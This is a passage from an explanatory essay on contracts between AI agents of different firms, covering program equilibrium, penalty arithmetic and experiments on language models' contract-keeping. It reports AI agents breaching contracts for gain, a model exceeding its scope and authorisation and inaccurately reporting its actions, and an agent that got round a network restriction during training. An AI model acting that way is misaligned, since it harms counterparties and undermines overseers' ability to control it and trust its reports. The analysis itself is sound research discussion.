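The agent standards can fill some of one another's gaps. Two companies could use A2A for messages, AP2 to prove authority, and LCP to record the terms and name an arbitrator. LCP is designed to work with such protocols. But someone would still have to write terms that both companies accept, and check that a spending limit in one standard meant the same thing in another.

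Combining the standards helps least with default remedies. The available refunds and penalties mostly concern a single purchase or task, and none of the agent standards appears to offer an equivalent of close-out netting. This hardly matters when an agent pays for something and receives it a second later, but it matters more for longer commitments like the year's plan in the worked purchase. If the buyer paid the full $25,000 in January and the seller went bankrupt in March, the LCP record would show exactly what the seller had promised, but the buyer would still have to wait with the other creditors for whatever money was left.

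## A master agreement between two AI agents, worked through

A master agreement could supply the default remedies that agent standards lack. For example, an animation studio and a drug laboratory might each own computers for AI work and be busy at different times of year, so each could lend the other its idle machines. Their AI agents would arrange the loans, and each firm could then keep or break its promise to lend.

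Each firm gains $3,000 if both lend and $1,000 if neither does. If only one lends, the firm that borrows without lending gains $5,000 and the other gains nothing.

| Studio's gain, laboratory's gain | Laboratory lends | Laboratory refuses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Studio lends | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Studio refuses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the laboratory does, the studio gains more by refusing. The laboratory is in the same position, so each refuses and gains 1, although each would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

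### Programs that read each other

Program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, offers a way out of the dilemma because the firms' programs can read each other before acting. The simplest cooperative program lends if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. Oesterheld (2022) traces this idea to work from the 1980s in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. If both firms submit this program, each gains 3. If only one does, its program refuses to lend and the other firm gains at most 1.

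Suppose the laboratory's programmer writes the same rule in a different order, as "refuse if the programs differ, otherwise lend". Both firms are as willing to cooperate as before, but the two texts no longer match, so both programs refuse and each firm gains 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Each programmer could add a list of approved programs, but somebody would have to choose them in advance. Adding an entry also changes the program, so everyone else's list would go out of date.

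Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot that looks at behaviour instead of wording. It lends if it can prove, from the axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will lend to it. When two FairBots meet, this looks circular, because each lends only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the circle. It applies when a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable. The system can then prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

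1. Take the statement "both programs lend".
2. If a proof of this statement exists, each program can find a proof that the other lends. Each program therefore lends, and the statement is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' definitions, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both programs lend. Each program finds the proof and lends.

The argument doesn't depend on how anyone wrote the programs, so it works even if they are in different programming languages. A practical version would search only for proofs up to a certain length, say a million characters, and the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

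Another approach is to run the other program and see what it does. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. To prevent this, Oesterheld's program has a small probability *ε* of lending without checking. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. If *ε* is 10%, the chain of simulations ends after ten runs on average. The last program in the chain lends, and the others copy it. A firm that always refused would gain 5 in 10% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.4. With these payoffs, *ε* can be as high as one-third. Above that, a firm could gain slightly more than 3 by refusing now and then.

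Oesterheld proves that his program and FairBot also cooperate with each other, while the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself cooperates with neither. But simulation becomes harder with more firms. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that if each program simulates two others, each simulation usually starts more than one new simulation, so the number of simulations can keep growing.

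Companies would struggle to use either method with today's agents. Nobody can prove much about what a large language model will do from its billions of numerical weights. To simulate the studio's agent, the laboratory would need a working copy of it, including its instructions, and A2A is designed to let companies keep those private. The studio could also replace its agent after the laboratory inspected it.

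### A shared text and the price of breaking it

The two firms could instead sign the same text. Each agent would check that the other's principal had signed the current version, without needing to read the other agent's code. The agents would still require an exact match, but of a public document that anyone can copy, so their developers could build them in completely different ways. The delivery firms' agents that rejected each other's wording could have reached a deal this way, since both principals would have accepted the same clause in advance.

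However, a signature gives less assurance than a program. In Tennenholtz's game, the program that a player inspects is also the one that acts, so reading it reveals what will happen. A signed text records only a promise, and each firm can still gain 2 by breaking it unless it would lose something as a result.

Let *q* be the probability that the other side detects and proves a breach, and *d* the responsible firm's loss from a proven breach. If the laboratory lends, the studio gains 3 by lending too. If the studio refuses, it gains 5 but expects to lose *qd*. Lending is a best reply when 3 ≥ 5 − *qd*, or when *qd* is at least 2.

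| Chance of proving a breach | Smallest cost that deters it |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | $2,000 |
| 80% | $2,500 |
| 50% | $4,000 |
| 10% | $20,000 |

A missed payment is easy to prove, so most ISDA promises belong near the top of this table. A promise about how someone uses a computer could belong much further down.

A firm also can't lose more than it has. If the studio signs through a subsidiary with only $1,500, a breach leaves it with at least $3,500 even when detection is certain, which is more than the $3,000 from lending. A larger penalty can't change this. The laboratory could ask for collateral first, but if it can prove only half of all breaches, it needs a $4,000 deposit to protect a loan from which each firm gains $3,000.

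An honest firm may also be penalized by mistake. Suppose this happens with probability *f*, and the penalty is a suspension from trading, so that neither firm gains from the other's punishment. Lending is then worth 3 − *fd*, and deterrence requires (*q* − *f*)*d* to be at least 2. If *q* is 50% and *f* is 30%, *d* must be at least 10. When *d* is 10, an honest firm expects to gain 3 − 3 = 0, which is less than the 1 it would get without any agreement, and a larger penalty would reduce its gain further. With these payoffs, the agreement is worth signing only if a real breach is at least twice as likely to lead to a penalty as honest conduct.

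The threat of losing future business can partly replace a penalty. If a breach ends the relationship, the firm responsible loses 2 on each later exchange of loans, so losing even one exchange that was certain to happen cancels the gain from the breach. But this incentive disappears on the last exchange.

### How language models treat their contracts

Language models tend to break contracts near the end. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol play the customer or the supplier in an eleven-week catering contract. They told the models to maximise their own gains and set no penalty for breach. Against a program that kept its promises unless the model broke one, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as a customer,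 typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food.

The models broke contracts about as often when they were easy to fulfil as when they were difficult. Breach fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when Sajja and Zimmermann told the models not to break the contract first or that the two sides would deal again, but the models also earned less. A principal therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, unless a breach costs it money. The overall pattern was similar in contracts for AI hosting, which is close to what the studio and the laboratory are trading.

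*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports a related result from Tewolde and colleagues, who tested six families of language models on four social dilemmas. All the models defected when no mechanism supported cooperation. Contracts and mediation sustained cooperation better than repeated play or reputation did.

In experiments from July 2026, *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested contracts that a computer enforced. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, plus a few green ones. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. The players can promise to supply the chips for each other's later steps, but they can break these promises.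 The researchers told the models playing the game to be selfish. Neither player needed help on 20 of the 80 boards, both did on 20, and only one did on 40.

Before moving, the models had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. The researchers compared three formats:

- An itemised contract lists particular squares and who pays for each. A computer then makes the payments automatically.
- A plain-language contract consists of the whole negotiation. Before each move, another language model acts as judge and decides whether the contract covers it.
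- A points contract gives one player some of the other's points for reaching the goal.

| Contract | Games in which both players reached the goal | Share of the highest possible joint score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 60% | 77% |
| Itemised | 79% | 89% |
| Plain-language | 57% | 75% |
| Points | 62% | 78% |

The plain-language contracts did worst in games where both players needed help. Both reached the goal in 46% of those games, compared with 61% without a contract. The judge's errors probably don't explain this, since it wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves. The plain-language contracts also covered about as many squares as the itemised ones. But neither kind usually covered enough squares, and models with plain-language contracts made fewer of the extra deals they still needed. When they declined a deal, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for models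 with itemised contracts.

Enforcement mattered most when one player was unreliable. The researchers paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B, a smaller model, on boards where both needed help. Without a contract, Qwen kept only 6 of its 133 promises, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points when it moved first and 3.2 when it moved second. With itemised contracts, those averages rose to 54 and 48.5.

When only one player needed help, itemised contracts raised that player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. So a laboratory with plenty of spare machines may see little reason to sign, as the asset managers did with resolution stays.

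The experiments are better evidence about wording than about deterrence, because itemised payments happened automatically and no player could refuse to pay or argue about the facts. The six models were well behind the best of 2026. They mostly played against copies of themselves, and all but one of them played each board only once per format. We don't yet know whether stronger models would handle plain-language contracts better.

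### An outline for the studio and the laboratory

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call an arrangement like this one federated governance. Several organisations run agents under agreed rules, and none of them can control the others' agents. Reid and colleagues leave aside cases in which the people behind an agent break the rules, but a master agreement has to cover those too. In outline, it might look like this:

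| Clause | What the firms could agree | Financial precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The agreement binds the two companies. Each lists the digital keys its agents use to sign | Strong for companies, none for agents' keys |
| Authority limits | One loan can be up to 500 machine-hours. Each firm can owe the other up to 5,000 | Partial: ISDA parties state that they have power to sign |
| Events of default | Hours still missing four hours after notice, insolvency, a false statement or a forbidden use of the machines | Strong, except for forbidden use |
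| Evidence | Signed logs from both firms and readings from an independent meter | Partial: FIX message logs |
| Close-out | The solvent firm values every unfinished loan and works out one net sum | Strong in contract, doubtful in insolvency law |
| Dispute forum | An automatic check of the hours, then a technical expert within two business days, then arbitration | Partial: credit committees and arbitration |
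| Amendment | An outside body publishes changes, which apply between firms that have both signed them | Strong: adherence protocols |

For each loan, the agents would exchange a short confirmation stating the number of hours, the dates and the type of machine. The July experiments suggest setting out these terms as itemised data. A code like those the Legal Context Protocol uses could identify which version of the master text applied.

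The authority limits would be part of the agreement, so both agents could check them before a deal. Chan and colleagues also propose certificates that state which tools an agent can use and how much autonomy it has. The issuer could revoke a certificate if the agent proved unsafe. ISDA had less need for anything like this because people with job titles and managers approved most early swaps.

Close-out netting would work much as it does for derivatives. Suppose the laboratory defaults while it owes the studio 800 hours of computing time in March and the studio owes it 500 hours in June. If replacement hours cost $4 each in March and $2 each in June, the studio has lost $3,200 worth of computing time and no longer has to provide $1,000 worth, so the laboratory owes it $2,200. Cloud companies publish prices for comparable machines, so valuing the hours should be easier than valuing AG Financial's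 credit protection was in 2009.

If the laboratory is bankrupt, however, a court might not enforce this calculation. Legislators wrote the netting exemptions for financial contracts, and they may not cover computing time. The laboratory's administrator could then demand the 500 hours without providing the 800. The firms could reduce this risk with collateral, or by keeping the number of hours each owes the other small and roughly equal.

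The standard text would also need rules for late and partial deliveries, and people who know the business would probably have to write them. The models in Sajja and Zimmermann's experiments negotiated such clauses only when prompted, and those clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

They would do well to start with a short agreement. Bucknall and colleagues describe how international committees in the 1980s tried to specify a complete set of network protocols before anyone had working versions. The committees' protocols lost to the simpler internet protocols, which engineers tested as they went. The studio and the laboratory could start with loans of machine-hours and add rules about conduct later. They would also need to decide who controls amendments. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a few people and companies make the decisions about today's agent protocols.

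### Four objections

Conduct is harder to define than payment. A meter can count the hours the laboratory provided, but it can't show whether the studio used them to attack another company's network or whether the laboratory's staff looked at the studio's unreleased film.

The firms could replace a vague promise with a promise about things they can observe. For example, the laboratory could agree that none of its staff will log in to a machine during a loan, and an outside company could keep the access records. This would raise *q*, but a precise rule leaves gaps, as engineered credit events showed. The laboratory might obey the rule and still copy the film from a backup. The objection is much stronger against a promise not to train a dangerous AI system. The lender can measure the computing time and electricity used but may be unable to tell what the calculation is for, so the ISDA model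 offers little help with such a promise.

Another difficulty is that a firm can copy its agent. If the studio started 1,000 copies and each could promise 500 hours, together they could commit the studio to 500,000 hours. The limit of 5,000 hours prevents this because it applies to the studio as a whole, and the laboratory can check it against its own records. The laboratory can't see what the studio's agents have promised to other companies, but a dealer has the same problem with its clients.

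The studio could also replace a careful agent with a reckless one that signs with the same key, and it would still owe whatever the new agent promised. Chan and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an agent instance, which has a particular user, history and set of tools. A certificate could apply to one instance and lapse when the studio changed the model or its tools. More seriously, somebody could set up a company with no money, let it sign and then abandon it. Collateral or a guarantee from the parent company would help, and ISDA's documents already provide for both.

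Disputes between agents may also arise faster than people can decide them. Outside reviewers have about twelve business days to decide a credit default swap question. In that time, two agents making a deal every minute would make more than 20,000 deals. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can overwhelm human oversight before anyone has time to intervene.

The firms can let a dispute take time if they limit how much is at stake until it is resolved. At $4 an hour, the 5,000-hour limit means each firm can owe at most $20,000 worth of loans. Once a firm reached the limit, its agents could make no new promises until it had provided some of the hours. The expert could also give a single ruling that covers every loan affected by the same question, as a Determinations Committee does for swaps. But if a dispute suspends the duty to lend, a firm that regrets its promises could invent a dispute to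 avoid keeping them, much as Firth Rixson stopped paying without terminating. The agreement would need a time limit on suspensions and a charge for claims that fail.

Finally, a developer may be unable to guarantee what its agent will do. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, the model also did not accurately report what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

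This may be hard to fix without making agents less useful. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance this persistence with keeping an agent within its limits. If OpenAI couldn't do this in time for its planned release, a studio that rents a model can hardly promise to do better.

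But the studio can promise to pay for any breach, intended or not, without guaranteeing its agent's conduct. A bank in default likewise can't excuse itself by blaming its software. Suppose the agent accidentally breaks the agreement on one loan in ten, without benefiting the studio. If *q* is 80% and *d* is $5,000, the studio expects to lose $400 per loan, which gives it a reason to pay for a more reliable agent or have a person approve large loans. The firms could also require agents to pass a test of whether they stay within their authority, since OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release. The inaccurate reports are a good reason to use the independent meter, because an agent's account of its own actions may be wrong.

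Compensation is a poor remedy for harm that nobody can undo. On 20 September, a different OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. In that time, an agent at the laboratory could copy the studio's film and post it online. Chan and colleagues suggest building tools that reverse an agent's actions, which could cancel a mistaken loan but couldn't recall the film once it was online.
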